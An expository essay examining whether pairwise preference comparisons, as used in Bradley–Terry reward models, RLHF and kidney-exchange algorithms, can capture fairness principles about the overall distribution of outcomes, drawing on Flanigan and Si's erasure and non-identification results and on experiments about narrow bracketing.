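# Whether pairwise preference data can capture distributional fairness in AI decision rules

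## Decision rules, local comparisons and fairness of the overall pattern

Pairwise preference data record which of two options people prefer. Researchers and companies collect such data to build automated systems that follow human values, such as systems that choose which of two patients receives a kidney or which of two replies a chatbot gives. People compare two possible outputs in one situation at a time, and a statistical model turns their answers into scores. The system then favours outputs with high scores. But many people also care how benefits and harms are distributed across all the situations a system will decide, and answers about single situations may not capture that concern.

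A decision rule is a fixed procedure that gives one output for each possible input, or case. In a local comparison, a respondent judges which of two outputs is better in one case, without being told about other cases. Both concepts follow Flanigan and Si's *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which examines what local comparisons can and cannot reveal about a person's view of a whole rule.

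In a simple example, a rule allocates 100 goods between two recipients, a and b. The goods are numbered 1 to 100 and are alike in every way that matters. In each case one good arrives and the rule must assign it to a or to b, so a whole rule is a list of 100 assignments. A local comparison is about one assignment on the list, such as whether good 37 should go to a or to b.

### Where local comparisons have been used

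The best-known collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public which of two groups a self-driving car should spare if it must hit one of them. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, reported 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The site was meant to study how people judge, but Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors to build a procedure that would decide what the car should do. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a separate model to the answers from each of 137 countries.

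Kidney exchange is closer to the running example. Patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm chooses the swaps. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people to imagine allocating a single kidney between two fictional patients. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and history of skin cancer, with two possible values for each, giving eight profiles and 28 pairs. Every respondent judged all 28 pairs. The researchers tested the resulting priorities only in simulation and advised against using them directly in a real exchange.

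Another setting is food donation, where Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked with the non-profit 412 Food Rescue on an algorithm that matches donations to recipient organisations. For language models, annotators compare two replies to the same prompt, and developers train the model towards the replies that score well. Many newer projects replace the human annotators with an AI, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, but the comparisons keep the same form.

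### From answers to scores, and from scores to a rule

Most of this work relies on a score model, which gives each output in a case one number and explains answers by differences between the numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. A lecture on language-model training, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling, the step that turns annotators' comparisons into a number for each reply. If V(y) is the score of output y, the probability that a respondent picks y over y′ is

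P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(y) − V(y′))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If a's score is 0.2 above b's, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or about 0.55, so the respondent should choose a about 55 times in 100. Fitting the model reverses this calculation, so 55 answers for a and 45 for b give an estimated gap of about 0.2.

When there are two options, some gap between their scores will always reproduce the observed percentage. Adding a third option usually makes the fit a compromise, because two gaps then have to produce three percentages. In an invented example from Freedman and colleagues, 63 of 100 people prefer the first patient to the second, 72 prefer the first to the third, and 58 prefer the second to the third. The best-fitting scores predict 64, 71 and 59.

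The formula predicts percentages, but the rule built on it does not hand out goods in those percentages. Under the model, the best rule is the one with the highest total score. That total is a sum over cases, so the best rule picks the higher-scoring output in every case. If the answers favour a by 55 to 45 for each of the 100 goods, the fitted rule gives all 100 to a and none to b, just as it would if they favoured a by 95 to 5.

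Whether that is a mistake depends on why the respondent gave 45 answers for b. A score model treats them as noise around a steady judgement that a has the slightly better claim. If that is right, a should get every good. But the same percentages would also result if the respondent was trying, one answer at a time, to keep things roughly even, and then the rule would be about as far from their wishes as a rule can be.

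In the kidney simulations, the matches depended almost entirely on how the profiles were ranked, not on the size of the gaps between their weights. The fitted weight was 1 for the top profile and only 0.236 for the runner-up. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the fitted weights with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the simulated matches hardly changed. Patients at the bottom of the ranking still received kidneys, because the algorithm used the weights only to break ties between plans with the maximum number of transplants. But when the weights did break a tie, they always did so in the same direction. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) objects that such an algorithm will "always choose" a young, healthy light drinker over a young, healthy heavy drinker, although respondents sometimes chose the other way.

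Changing the voting method does not help once a single score model represents the whole population. Noothigattu and colleagues use the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They prove that for both models the highest-scoring option wins or ties under plurality voting, points systems and most other common methods.

Language models show a softer version of the same effect. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, that keeps the trained model close to the original. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that if the original model was equally likely to give either of two replies, the trained model's odds between them are the population's odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 split of opinion becomes 99.9999% for the majority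 reply. By the same formula, a 55–45 split becomes roughly 88–12, and at β = 0.01, the low end of normal practice, a model trained on that 55–45 split gives the minority reply about once in 500 million answers. With no penalty, the model gives the top reply every time, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem. Researchers call this preference collapse, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes it as a further amplification of majority views.

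Slocum and colleagues also propose a modified penalty that can bring the output back to the population's 55–45 split. This represents opinion better, but the system would still draw each reply independently of what it had given anyone else.

### Three principles about the whole pattern

Proportionality is the principle that each group should receive a set share of the total benefit or harm. Flanigan and Si score a rule by squaring the gap between each group's actual share and its target, then adding up the squares; a smaller sum is better. If groups a and b each have a target of one half, a 50–50 division is perfect and the winner-takes-all rule is as bad as any rule could be. A believer in proportionality can't say who should get good 37 without knowing how the other 99 goods are divided, because it should go to a if b is getting most of them and to b if a is.

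Egalitarianism holds that the distribution should favour those who end up with least, or reduce the gaps between people. Flanigan and Si's version rates a rule by the average benefit of whoever does worst under it, so a rule that gives everything to a rates zero. When each good is worth the same to both recipients, an egalitarian will want the same 50–50 division as before. If each good instead benefits b twice as much as it benefits a, someone who wants equal numbers of awards will stay at 50–50, but an egalitarian will give about two-thirds of the goods to a so that both benefit equally. On this view, good 37 should go to whoever has benefited less, which again depends on the other cases.

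Equal treatment concerns matched cases rather than totals. It requires that cases differing only in an irrelevant trait be decided alike. Suppose the files for goods 37 and 38 are identical except that the second records a different religion for a. Under equal treatment, both goods should go to a or both to b, and either outcome is acceptable. Flanigan and Si measure the fraction of such pairs that a rule decides consistently. The rule that gives a all 100 goods decides every pair consistently. A rule that alternates between a and b satisfies proportionality, but it gives goods 37 and 38 to different people only because of their serial numbers. The two principles can therefore conflict even in this example.

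### Four kinds of independence, and a fifth

Economists and philosophers use "independence" for several different requirements, and it is easy to mistake a violation of one for a violation of another.

- Separability across cases: a principle's verdict in one case does not depend on the background rule, meaning whatever the rule is assumed to do in all the other cases. A person who gives good 37 to b because a is getting the other 99 violates it.
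- Separability across persons: the ranking of two distributions ignores the level of anyone who fares the same in both. Take a person who cares only about gaps, and who must choose between 2 units each for a and b and 3 units each. They will choose 2 each if a third person, c, has 2, and 3 each if c has 3, which violates the condition.
- Arrow's independence condition, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow: the social ranking of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two options. The Borda count, a voting method that awards points by position, violates it, because a can overtake b when a voter merely moves c.
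- The independence axiom for lotteries: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, must not change which is preferred. A person who is indifferent between giving the good to a and giving it to b, but who would rather toss a coin than do either, violates it.

Of these conditions, only separability across cases bears directly on whether a question about good 37 makes sense by itself. It is also the condition that score models assume, as Flanigan and Si prove. Arrow's condition is about how to combine several people's rankings, so a single respondent can neither satisfy nor violate it. The lottery axiom concerns chance, and separability across persons concerns recipients within one distribution.

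Bradley–Terry also has its own condition, the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959. The axiom requires that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. If choices between a and b run 55 to 45, and a new recipient c attracts 20% of the choices, then a and b must divide the remaining 80% as 44 to 36. Hamilton and colleagues derive the model from this axiom, which implies that every option has a fixed positive weight and that its chance of being chosen from any menu is its weight divided by the total weight on the menu. For a menu of two options, writing each weight as exp(V) gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

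People often call both Luce's axiom and Arrow's condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Luce's axiom concerns the probabilities of someone's choices from a menu. Every menu in the running example has two entries, with no third option to add, so the axiom cannot fail. This holds however strongly the right answer for good 37 depends on the other 99 goods. Replacing Bradley–Terry with a model that doesn't assume Luce's axiom would therefore not help a learner detect proportionality.

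*Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course text, blurs this distinction. It lists among violations of Luce's axiom a conference reviewer who has already reviewed two similar papers and is now less interested in a third. Arguably, the change is in what the reviewer has already received, while the options on offer may be the same, so the example looks more like a failure of separability across cases. One of the course's suggested remedies, adding the reviewer's current workload to the model, fits that reading because it brings in information from outside the case.

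A respondent may hold a principle about the whole pattern but have to answer about good 37 alone. The principle may have no effect on the answers, so that a committed egalitarian and a person with no interest in equality produce the same data. More data would not solve this problem. Alternatively, the principle may affect the answers, but a learner that assumes separability across cases may mistake the effect for something else, such as a simple preference for a. A better learner might avoid this mistake. We therefore need to ask whether each principle affects local comparisons and, if so, whether a learner can interpret the effect correctly.

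## Why local comparisons can leave no trace of a fairness principle

Whether a principle such as egalitarianism affects local comparisons depends on how the respondent turns a view of the whole rule into an answer about one case, so we need a model of that step.

In the model that Flanigan and Si propose, each principle a person holds (they call it a "priority") assigns a number u to every possible rule, with higher numbers for better rules. They scale the numbers so that no two rules are more than 1 apart. A person may hold several principles, with weights that add up to 1, and a rule's overall value is the weighted sum of its numbers. Regret is the overall value of the best rule minus that of the rule the learner ends up with. Flanigan and Si use the weighted sum to measure how badly the learning has gone, and don't claim that people really prefer the rule with the highest sum.

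### From a view of the whole rule to one answer

Suppose the question is whether good 37 should go to a or to b. Take any background rule F, which fixes what happens to the other 99 goods. Flanigan and Si compare two versions of F that differ only in who gets good 37:

gap under F = u(F with good 37 to a) − u(F with good 37 to b)

If the gap is positive, the principle favours a, given that background. If it is negative, the principle favours b.

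But the question doesn't specify a background rule, and there are 2^100 of them, or about 1.3 × 10^30. For each principle, the respondent must reduce the gaps under all these rules to one number. The model allows any method that meets two conditions. The order of the background rules must not matter, so none has a special status. And if the gap is the same under every background rule, the summary must equal that gap. The unweighted average and the maximum both meet these conditions.

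The total κ is the sum of each principle's average gap multiplied by its weight. The probability that the respondent picks a then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with βκ in place of the difference between two scores. β measures how consistently the respondent answers, and a large β means little noise.

The average is the gap a person would expect if someone tossed a fair coin to allocate each of the other 99 goods, so a respondent can judge it without adding up 10^30 numbers. A respondent who averages is in effect answering the question "Who should get good 37 if chance decides who gets each of the other goods?"

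### What a score model takes for granted

A principle is separable across cases exactly when the gap between two outputs is the same number under every background rule. A principle that always favoured a, but more strongly when a had received little elsewhere, would not qualify, because the size of the gap would change even though its sign would not.

Flanigan and Si prove that score models are exactly the special case of their model in which every principle is separable across cases and the respondent always gives a decisive answer. One half of the proof starts with a score for each output in each case and treats the sum of the scores of a rule's outputs as a principle. Changing who gets good 37 changes only one term of the sum, by an amount that doesn't depend on the other terms, so the principle is separable.

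The other half recovers the value of whole rules from scores for single outputs. We start from any rule and score each output by the overall value of that rule with the one output swapped in. We can then reach any other rule by changing one case at a time. The resulting changes in value add up to the whole difference between the two rules, because the intermediate values cancel (a telescoping sum). Separability ensures that each step changes the value by as much as it would have if taken first, directly from the starting rule. The single-output scores therefore determine the size of every step, and the rule with the best total score also has the best overall value.

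With only two goods, the argument gives a test that fits on one line. Write ab for the rule that gives good 1 to a and good 2 to b, and likewise aa, ba and bb. Moving good 2 from b to a must be worth the same whether a or b has good 1, so u(aa) − u(ab) = u(ba) − u(bb), or

u(aa) + u(bb) = u(ab) + u(ba)

A preference for giving goods to a satisfies the equation. If the value of a rule is the fraction of goods that a gets, both sides equal 1. Egalitarianism does not satisfy it, because on Flanigan and Si's scale the two even divisions, ab and ba, have value 1 and the two lopsided rules have value 0, so the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

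Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train a system by rewarding its individual actions, found the same limit earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no standard reward can express certain tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a two-state counterexample from that paper, in which the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. These policies correspond to the rules ab and ba. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general condition that if two policies are both optimal under some reward, any policy that mixes their actions must be optimal too. The task "always go in the same direction", which has the same structure as equal treatment, therefore fits no reward function, since a policy that went left in one state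 and right in another would count as equally good.

The equation for two goods leads to the same conclusion. If ab and ba are both best, with value 1, the right side is 2, and the left side can reach 2 only if aa and bb are also best.

These results are about what a set of scores can express. They would hold even if an engineer knew exactly what the respondent wanted, so they don't settle whether the respondent's answers contain information about the principle.

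### Two goods and four rules

Flanigan and Si's main example has two goods, which arrive equally often and are worth the same to both recipients. In the local comparison for good 1, the background rule's choice for that good doesn't matter because the comparison overrides it. The four background rules therefore reduce to two situations, each counted twice. The table gives the gap in both situations for egalitarianism and for proportionality with a target share of one half for each recipient.

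| Good 2 goes to | Giving good 1 to a makes | Giving good 1 to b makes | Egalitarian gap | Proportional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | aa | ba | 0 − 1 = −1 | −1/2 − 0 = −1/2 |
| b | ab | bb | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − (−1/2) = +1/2 |

The proportional values come from the squared misses described earlier. An even division meets both targets. A lopsided rule misses each by one half, so its squared misses sum to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

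Both columns average to zero, and so do the corresponding columns for good 2. Someone who cares only about equality will therefore answer both questions as if by tossing a coin. Their preference under each background rule is as strong as the scale allows, with a gap of 1, but it favors a under half the rules and b under the other half. Flanigan and Si call a principle perfectly inseparable if the background rules divide into two groups of equal size, with a gap of +δ throughout one group and −δ throughout the other.

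Their example for equal treatment needs a third recipient. Recipients a and a′ are alike except that they belong to different protected groups. The rule chooses between a and b in one case, and between a′ and b in the other. Equal treatment requires it to choose b in both cases or in neither. Rules that do this have value 1, and the two rules that choose b in only one case have value 0.

In the case with a and b, choosing a gains 1 if a′ wins the other case and loses 1 if b wins it. The average is again zero, and the same holds for the case with a′ and b.

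An egalitarian wants the two goods in the first example to go to different people, while a believer in equal treatment wants the two cases in the second example to be decided the same way. Although they want opposite patterns, both answer the comparisons 50–50, as does someone who doesn't care at all.

These examples show that the three principles can be perfectly inseparable, not that they always are. Flanigan and Si have a more general result about egalitarianism for ordinary inseparability, which requires only that the favoured output change with the background rule. The result applies when there are at least three recipients, every pair of recipients competes for every good with some positive probability, and people benefit only from goods they receive. Then, for any question about whether *a* or *b* should get a good, some background rule gives *a* nothing elsewhere and gives everyone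 else something. Under that rule, the worst-off person has zero unless *a* gets this good, so an egalitarian must choose *a*. Another background rule gives *b* nothing elsewhere, and an egalitarian must then choose *b*.

### Erasure

Most people hold more than one principle, so someone with a perfectly inseparable principle will usually hold others that do affect their answers. Flanigan and Si prove that the inseparable principle doesn't change the balance between those others. If you delete every perfectly inseparable principle from a person's list and scale up the remaining weights so that they add to 1 again, the answers to every local comparison keep the same probabilities, provided β is adjusted to match.

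Asking about b over a instead of a over b changes the sign of every gap. Since half the gaps were +δ and half were −δ, the reversed collection contains the same numbers as the original. Any summary that ignores the order of the background rules, such as the average or the maximum, must therefore give the same result for both. The principle then adds as much support to b as to a, and the two contributions cancel. The proof also works when the principles are not combined as a weighted sum, as long as adding one more principle leaves the trade-offs among the others unchanged.

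The equality principle's only effect is the change in β. Suppose a is the respondent's relative, b is a stranger, and the respondent puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on favouring family. For each of the two goods, the family principle has a gap of 1/2, so κ is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. With β = 10, the respondent picks a 62% of the time. Someone with the same β who cared only about family would pick a more than 99% of the time. But someone who cared only about family and answered less steadily, with β = 1, would also pick a 62% of the time. The learner isn't given β, so the egalitarian's 62% looks like a noisy preference for family.

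If someone could measure β separately, they could infer from the 62% that family carried only a tenth of the weight, but not what carried the other nine-tenths.

Suppose a learner assumes separability, for example by fitting a Bradley–Terry model. If the person's remaining principles are all separable, the learner will find a score model that fits the answers perfectly but leaves out the hidden principle. Flanigan and Si call this erasure. It happens even if every question is repeated without limit, so a larger survey would only make the learner more confident in the wrong model.

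The second kind of learner accounts for perfectly inseparable principles, and may even be given the respondent's complete list of principles, with only the weights left to estimate. It can't determine the weight of a perfectly inseparable principle either, because any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1 is consistent with the answers. (At exactly 1, the other principles would have no weight and every answer would be a coin toss.) Flanigan and Si call this non-identification. It is the more serious of the two results because no improvement to the learner can solve this problem while the questions remain local comparisons.

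The cost can be nearly as high as it could possibly be. Let equality have weight 1 − ε and family weight ε, with ε below one half. The four rules then have these values:

| Rule | Equality | Family | Overall value | Overall value at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 1 | ε | 0.10 |
| ab or ba | 1 | 1/2 | 1 − ε/2 | 0.95 |
| bb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The data show only a preference for family, so the learner picks aa, which gives both goods to the relative. Its regret is (1 − ε/2) − ε = 1 − 3ε/2. The worst possible rule, bb, has regret 1 − ε/2. (Flanigan and Si's main text misprints bb's regret as 1 − ε, but their appendix corrects it.) At ε = 0.1, the two regrets are 0.85 and 0.95. They differ by ε, which is smaller for more egalitarian respondents, so the learned rule is closer to the worst one when the respondent is more egalitarian.

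The learned rule would be right for some people. When family carries more than two-thirds of the weight, ε exceeds 1 − ε/2 and aa is the best rule. Such a person, with a different β, can give exactly the same answers as the committed egalitarian. The data therefore can't distinguish someone for whom "always family" is the best rule from someone for whom it is almost the worst.

### Misreading

If the target shares are unequal, proportionality does affect the answers, but this may not help. In Flanigan and Si's second example, the respondent cares only about proportionality, and the target is 1/2 + ε for a and 1/2 − ε for b, with ε below 1/4. The two goods are the same as before. Giving both to b is now slightly worse than giving both to a. The gap in favour of giving good 1 to a is therefore 1/2 + 2ε when good 2 goes to b, and −1/2 + 2ε when good 2 goes to a. The average is 2ε, a slight lean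 towards a, and the result for good 2 is the same.

If the targets are 55% and 45%, then ε = 0.05 and the lean is 0.1. A respondent with β = 2 chooses a in 55 of 100 comparisons, and the score model gives everything to a, as in the example of the 100 goods. The best rules are the even divisions, ab and ba. The learned rule, aa, has a regret of 1/2 − 2ε = 0.4, and the worst rule, bb, has a regret of 1/2 + 2ε = 0.6.

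With enough data, tiny differences in the target can produce opposite extremes. A target of 50.1% for a leads to "always a", and a target of 49.9% leads to "always b", even though respondents with either target would be content with an even division.

In the two-good example, proportionality does affect the answers, but the learner mistakes it for a preference for *a*. In general, a learner that knew which principles a person held might interpret the answers correctly, and Flanigan and Si propose giving it that information. That would not be enough here, because a plain preference for *a* produces the same lean on both goods. If the list of principles included both, the learner could not tell how much weight to give each.

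A misreading doesn't necessarily produce a poor fit either. Flanigan and Si point out that inseparable principles can produce answers that no score model reproduces, such as a cycle in which a person prefers y to y′, y′ to y″, and y″ to y. They suggest that this may explain some of the inconsistency researchers find in comparison data. But scores always fit when each case has only two outputs, and they fit for any number of outputs if the respondent averages. The average gap between two outputs is the average value of the rules with the first output minus the average value of the rules with the second. Each output therefore has its own number, and the answers depend on differences between those numbers, which is all a score model requires. So a Bradley–Terry model can fit perfectly even when the respondent's principles are far from separable.

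Under the coin-toss interpretation of the average, the learned rule picks the output in each case that would be best if coin tosses decided all the other cases. This goes wrong because the learned rule, rather than a coin toss, decides those cases too.

### If some background rules count more than others

The erasure result assumes that the respondent gives every background rule equal weight, but real respondents may expect some rules more than others. Someone asked about a kidney may believe that hospitals already favour younger patients, and someone asked about food donations may believe that one neighbourhood usually gets them.

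Suppose an egalitarian is asked who should get good 1 and thinks there is an 80% chance that good 2 will go to a. Weighting the two egalitarian gaps by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6, a strong preference for b. If they expect a to get the other good whichever good they are asked about, they will prefer b both times. The learned rule will then give b everything, which an egalitarian considers as bad as giving everything to a. The principle has clearly affected the answers, but the learner has inferred the wrong rule from them. The gaps cancel exactly only if the respondent considers the two possibilities equally likely.

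Work on voting gives some reason to think that people trying to answer well would use such expectations. In *Combinatorial Voting*, Ahn and Oliveros (2012) study elections that decide several issues at once, where a voter's preference on one issue may depend on the result of another. It would be odd for such a voter to give a near-certain result and a far-fetched one equal weight. A survey respondent has less at stake and may have no idea what the background is, so equal weighting seems more plausible there, though it is still an assumption.

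Cancellation can also occur when the respondent does no averaging. A respondent might always picture one definite outcome for good 2 and answer firmly on that basis. If half the time they picture a getting it, they will choose b then and a otherwise, and the data will show 50–50. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such an unrecorded influence "hidden context", meaning information that affects the answers but isn't an input to the learned model. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines answers across hidden contexts by the Borda count, which with two options is how often each one wins. The learner therefore averages even if no respondent does, and the result depends on how often people picture each background.

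### How much symmetry the cancellation needs

Flanigan and Si's definition of perfect inseparability is so strict that egalitarianism no longer meets it when a third good is added. Suppose three equal goods arrive equally often. On the egalitarian scale, a 2–1 division has value 2/3 and a 3–0 division has value 0. If the other two goods both go to a, the gap for good 1 is −2/3. If they both go to b, it is +2/3. If a and b get one each, whoever gets good 1 ends up with two, so the gap is zero, which the definition does not allow.

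The principle still leaves no trace in the answers. The proof needs only that the collection of gaps stay the same when every sign is reversed, and this collection does. The same holds for the 100 goods, where every background rule has a mirror image that swaps a and b throughout. If a principle values a rule and its mirror image equally, its gap under the mirror image is the negative of its gap under the original, so the gaps come in opposite pairs. Egalitarianism meets this condition when the goods are worth the same to both recipients, as do equal treatment and proportionality with equal targets. In that setting, none of the three would leave a trace in the answers about any good, provided that the respondent gives all background rules equal weight.

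Real recipients usually differ in how much they need and how much they would gain, and egalitarianism will then usually affect the answers somewhat. A learner that assumes separability can get the right rule for an egalitarian when each recipient has a better claim to a different good. Suppose that good 1 is worth 1 to a and 1/2 to b, and good 2 is worth 1/2 to a and 1 to b. For an egalitarian, ab now has value 1, ba has value 1/2, and the lopsided rules still have value 0. On good 1 the two gaps are +1 and −1/2, which average to a lean of 1/4 towards a. On good 2 there is an equal lean towards b, so the score model picks ab, which is the best rule. The learner goes wrong when the asymmetry favours the same person on every good, as it does with unequal target shares.

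For equal treatment, the average gap is zero however much the recipients a and b differ. Equal treatment depends only on whether the two decisions in a matched pair of cases correspond. Exactly as many background rules choose one of the two corresponding outputs as choose the other, so the effects cancel.

### Letting respondents say that they are torn

So far the respondent has had to choose a or b. Flanigan and Si's full model also allows the answers "indifferent" and "torn". Whether these answers would help depends on how the respondent combines the background rules.

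The model keeps separate totals for the two sides. For each principle, the respondent summarises the gaps in favour of a, and separately the gaps in favour of b. Negative summaries count as zero. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives a total s⁺ for a and a total s⁻ for b. Two quantities then determine the answer:

r = s⁺ + s⁻ (how much is at stake)

κ = s⁺ − s⁻ (how far a is ahead)

If r is below a threshold τ_r, the person is indifferent. If r is at least τ_r but the lead in either direction is less than a fraction τ_κ of r, the person is torn. Otherwise they have a clear preference.

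With averaging, a perfectly inseparable principle contributes zero to both totals, so it affects neither r nor κ. A pure egalitarian will therefore report indifference, just as a person with no view would. If the respondent instead uses the maximum, judging each side by the background rule most favourable to it, an egalitarian thinks that a must have good 1 in case b gets the other good, and that b must have good 1 in case a gets the other good. Both thoughts count at full strength, so the principle adds δ times its weight to each side, which leaves κ unchanged and raises r by twice that amount.

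The table shows the result for good 1 with no noise. Both thresholds are 0.25, as in one of Flanigan and Si's simulations.

| Respondent | Combines background rules by | s⁺ | s⁻ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family only | average or maximum | 0.50 | 0 | a |
| 90% equality, 10% family | average | 0.05 | 0 | indifferent |
| 90% equality, 10% family | maximum | 0.95 | 0.90 | torn |

When forced to choose, the two egalitarians behave identically, because κ is 0.05 for both. If the survey allows other answers, the egalitarian who uses the maximum will say they are torn (about 98% of the time with noise at β = 10). The averaging egalitarian will say "indifferent", which shows that family matters little to them but gives no sign that anything else matters more.

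Changing the order in which a person combines their reasons can produce the same result as using the maximum. Flanigan and Si assume that people first combine the background rules within each principle and then combine the principles. Suppose a person instead works out the support for each side under one background rule at a time, then averages across the rules. The same egalitarian then has support of 0.50 for a and 0.45 for b, and is again torn. So the hidden principle can show up in the respondent's answers only if they keep the reasons for a and the reasons for b separate, rather than letting them cancel first.

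Even then, an answer of "torn" would show only that the respondent sees strong reasons on both sides. Two ordinary separable principles can produce the same answer, as when one patient is a relative and the other is much younger. A believer in equal treatment would also report being torn between a and b in the matched cases, just as an egalitarian would over good 1, although the believer in equal treatment wants the two decisions to match and the egalitarian wants them to differ.

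## How people answer local comparisons when they care about the whole

The erasure theorem assumes that respondents weight every background rule equally. Nobody does this deliberately for 2^100 rules, and there are much simpler ways to answer. A respondent could judge good 37 as if it were the only good, guess who is getting the other goods and answer accordingly, or balance good 37 against their own earlier answers. There is some evidence for each of these habits, though most of it comes from studies of other questions.

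### Equalising only the part on offer

Economists call the habit of deciding one part of a problem as if the rest did not exist "narrow bracketing." Exley and Kessler (2020), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, looked for it in decisions about other people's pay. In their main experiment, 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, decided how much to take away from each of two other participants. Both participants held small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. The worker had to remove 80 cents in total, either 40 from each participant or 60 from one and 20 from the other. Every worker saw 13 pairs of holdings twice, removing small tokens one time and large tokens the other. The sums of money were the same both times, so anyone who cared only about total pay should have made the same choice twice.

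Many choices did not equalize the two participants' total earnings. In one pair, the first participant had 140 small and 70 large tokens, worth $2.80, and the second had 100 small and 70 large, worth $2.40. Taking 60 cents from the first and 20 cents from the second would leave both with $2.20. Workers did this in 66% of choices when removing small tokens, but in only 47% when removing large tokens. In another 47% of the large-token choices, they took equal amounts from both participants, which kept the number of large tokens equal but left the second participant 40 cents behind.

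In other pairs, both participants started with $2.80, but one had more small tokens and the other had more large ones. Taking equal amounts from both would have kept their pay equal. Yet in 28–29% of choices, people evened out the participants' holdings of the type of token on offer, which left one participant 40 cents poorer than the other. Across all decisions where the two kinds of equality conflicted, people chose the narrow kind 28% to 48% of the time. Exley and Kessler treat 48% as an upper bound because, in the decisions behind that figure, the narrow choice also took the same amount from each person, which some people like for its own sake.

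Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the result. Exley and Kessler repeated the experiment with 284 people who had first shown they could convert tokens into cents. An option was still 9 to 13 percentage points more popular when it evened out the tokens on offer, compared with 15 to 18 points in the original experiment. Among those who also passed attention checks, the effect was 18 to 21 points. The journal version, *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed* (2024), extends the finding to tax policy and workers' pay, and says more cautiously that people "sometimes" behave this way.

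Most earlier work on narrow bracketing concerns other kinds of choice, often under uncertainty. Economists had long suspected that it also explains why people in experiments share the experimenter's money evenly while ignoring who is richer outside the laboratory. But people may ignore outside wealth because they don't know about it. That can't explain the results of the token experiment, where both participants' full holdings were on the screen.

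This experiment is still quite different from a survey about 100 goods. The experimenters paid out only one of each worker's 26 decisions, chosen at random, so workers had no reason to balance one decision against another. The workers ignored part of the same two people's pay, which was displayed in front of them. If people overlook that, it is hard to believe that they consider what might happen to 99 goods that nobody has mentioned.

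### What a learner would make of narrow answers

Suppose an egalitarian who brackets narrowly has to say which of two recipients should get good 37, which is indivisible and worth the same to both. Both choices are equally unequal, so the respondent might as well choose at random. This produces the same 50–50 answers as averaging over all the background rules, even though the respondent has not considered any of them. For such goods, egalitarianism can disappear from the data even if the theorem's assumption about respondents is false.

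The two habits lead to different answers when the goods differ in value. In the earlier example, good 1 is worth 1 to a and 1/2 to b, and good 2 is worth 1/2 to a and 1 to b. An egalitarian who averages leans towards giving each person the good they value more. A narrow egalitarian who wants to reduce gaps gives good 1 to b, because that creates a gap of 1/2 instead of 1, and gives good 2 to a for the same reason. A score model fitted to the narrow egalitarian's answers gives each person the good they value less. They end up equal, but each gets half of what they could have had.

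Narrow answers do less harm when a case allows an even split, such as giving half of a food donation to each of two charities. A narrow egalitarian will always choose the split, and a rule that always splits also produces equality overall if the charities started out equal. If they didn't, the rule preserves the existing gap, as 47% of the choices did in the first token example.

If a learner represented the options only in cents, the token answers would also look like two different answers to the same question. The learner would treat the difference as noise, although much of it came from the type of token.

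When the imbalance was in the type of token that the workers were removing, 60–67% of choices corrected it, which is more encouraging for survey designers. The display made these decisions similar to local comparisons with running totals, which also state what each party has received so far. People respond to such information, but more reliably when it is in the same units as the decision.

### Twenty people talk about kidneys

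In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public and asked them to explain their answers aloud. Participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys, and each made three comparisons between two patients. The descriptions gave each patient's expected extra years of life, number of dependents, obesity level, future working hours, years on the waiting list and serious crimes. The interviewers also told participants that they were recommending a policy for future kidneys, which gave them a good opportunity to raise concerns about the whole pattern of allocations.

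Participants did raise fairness, mostly as a view about which facts should count. Four said that whoever had waited longest should come first. Three objected to considering factors such as criminal records because this could worsen existing social biases. Almost everyone ruled out race, gender, religion and sexual orientation.

A score model can handle all of these instructions by giving some features a positive weight and others none. Waiting time even brings a little of the background into the case, since it measures how long a patient has gone without a kidney. The worry about social bias is different because it concerns the pattern across patients. But the participants' remedy was to leave a feature out of each comparison, which doesn't guarantee any group a particular share. The remaining features, such as expected years of life, could still favour one group over another.

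None of the participants Keswani and colleagues quote asks who received the other kidneys. Four said they needed more information, but the information they lacked was about the patients. This is weak evidence because the interviewers did not ask about other cases, but it fits narrow judgement better than a habit of imagining what happens elsewhere.

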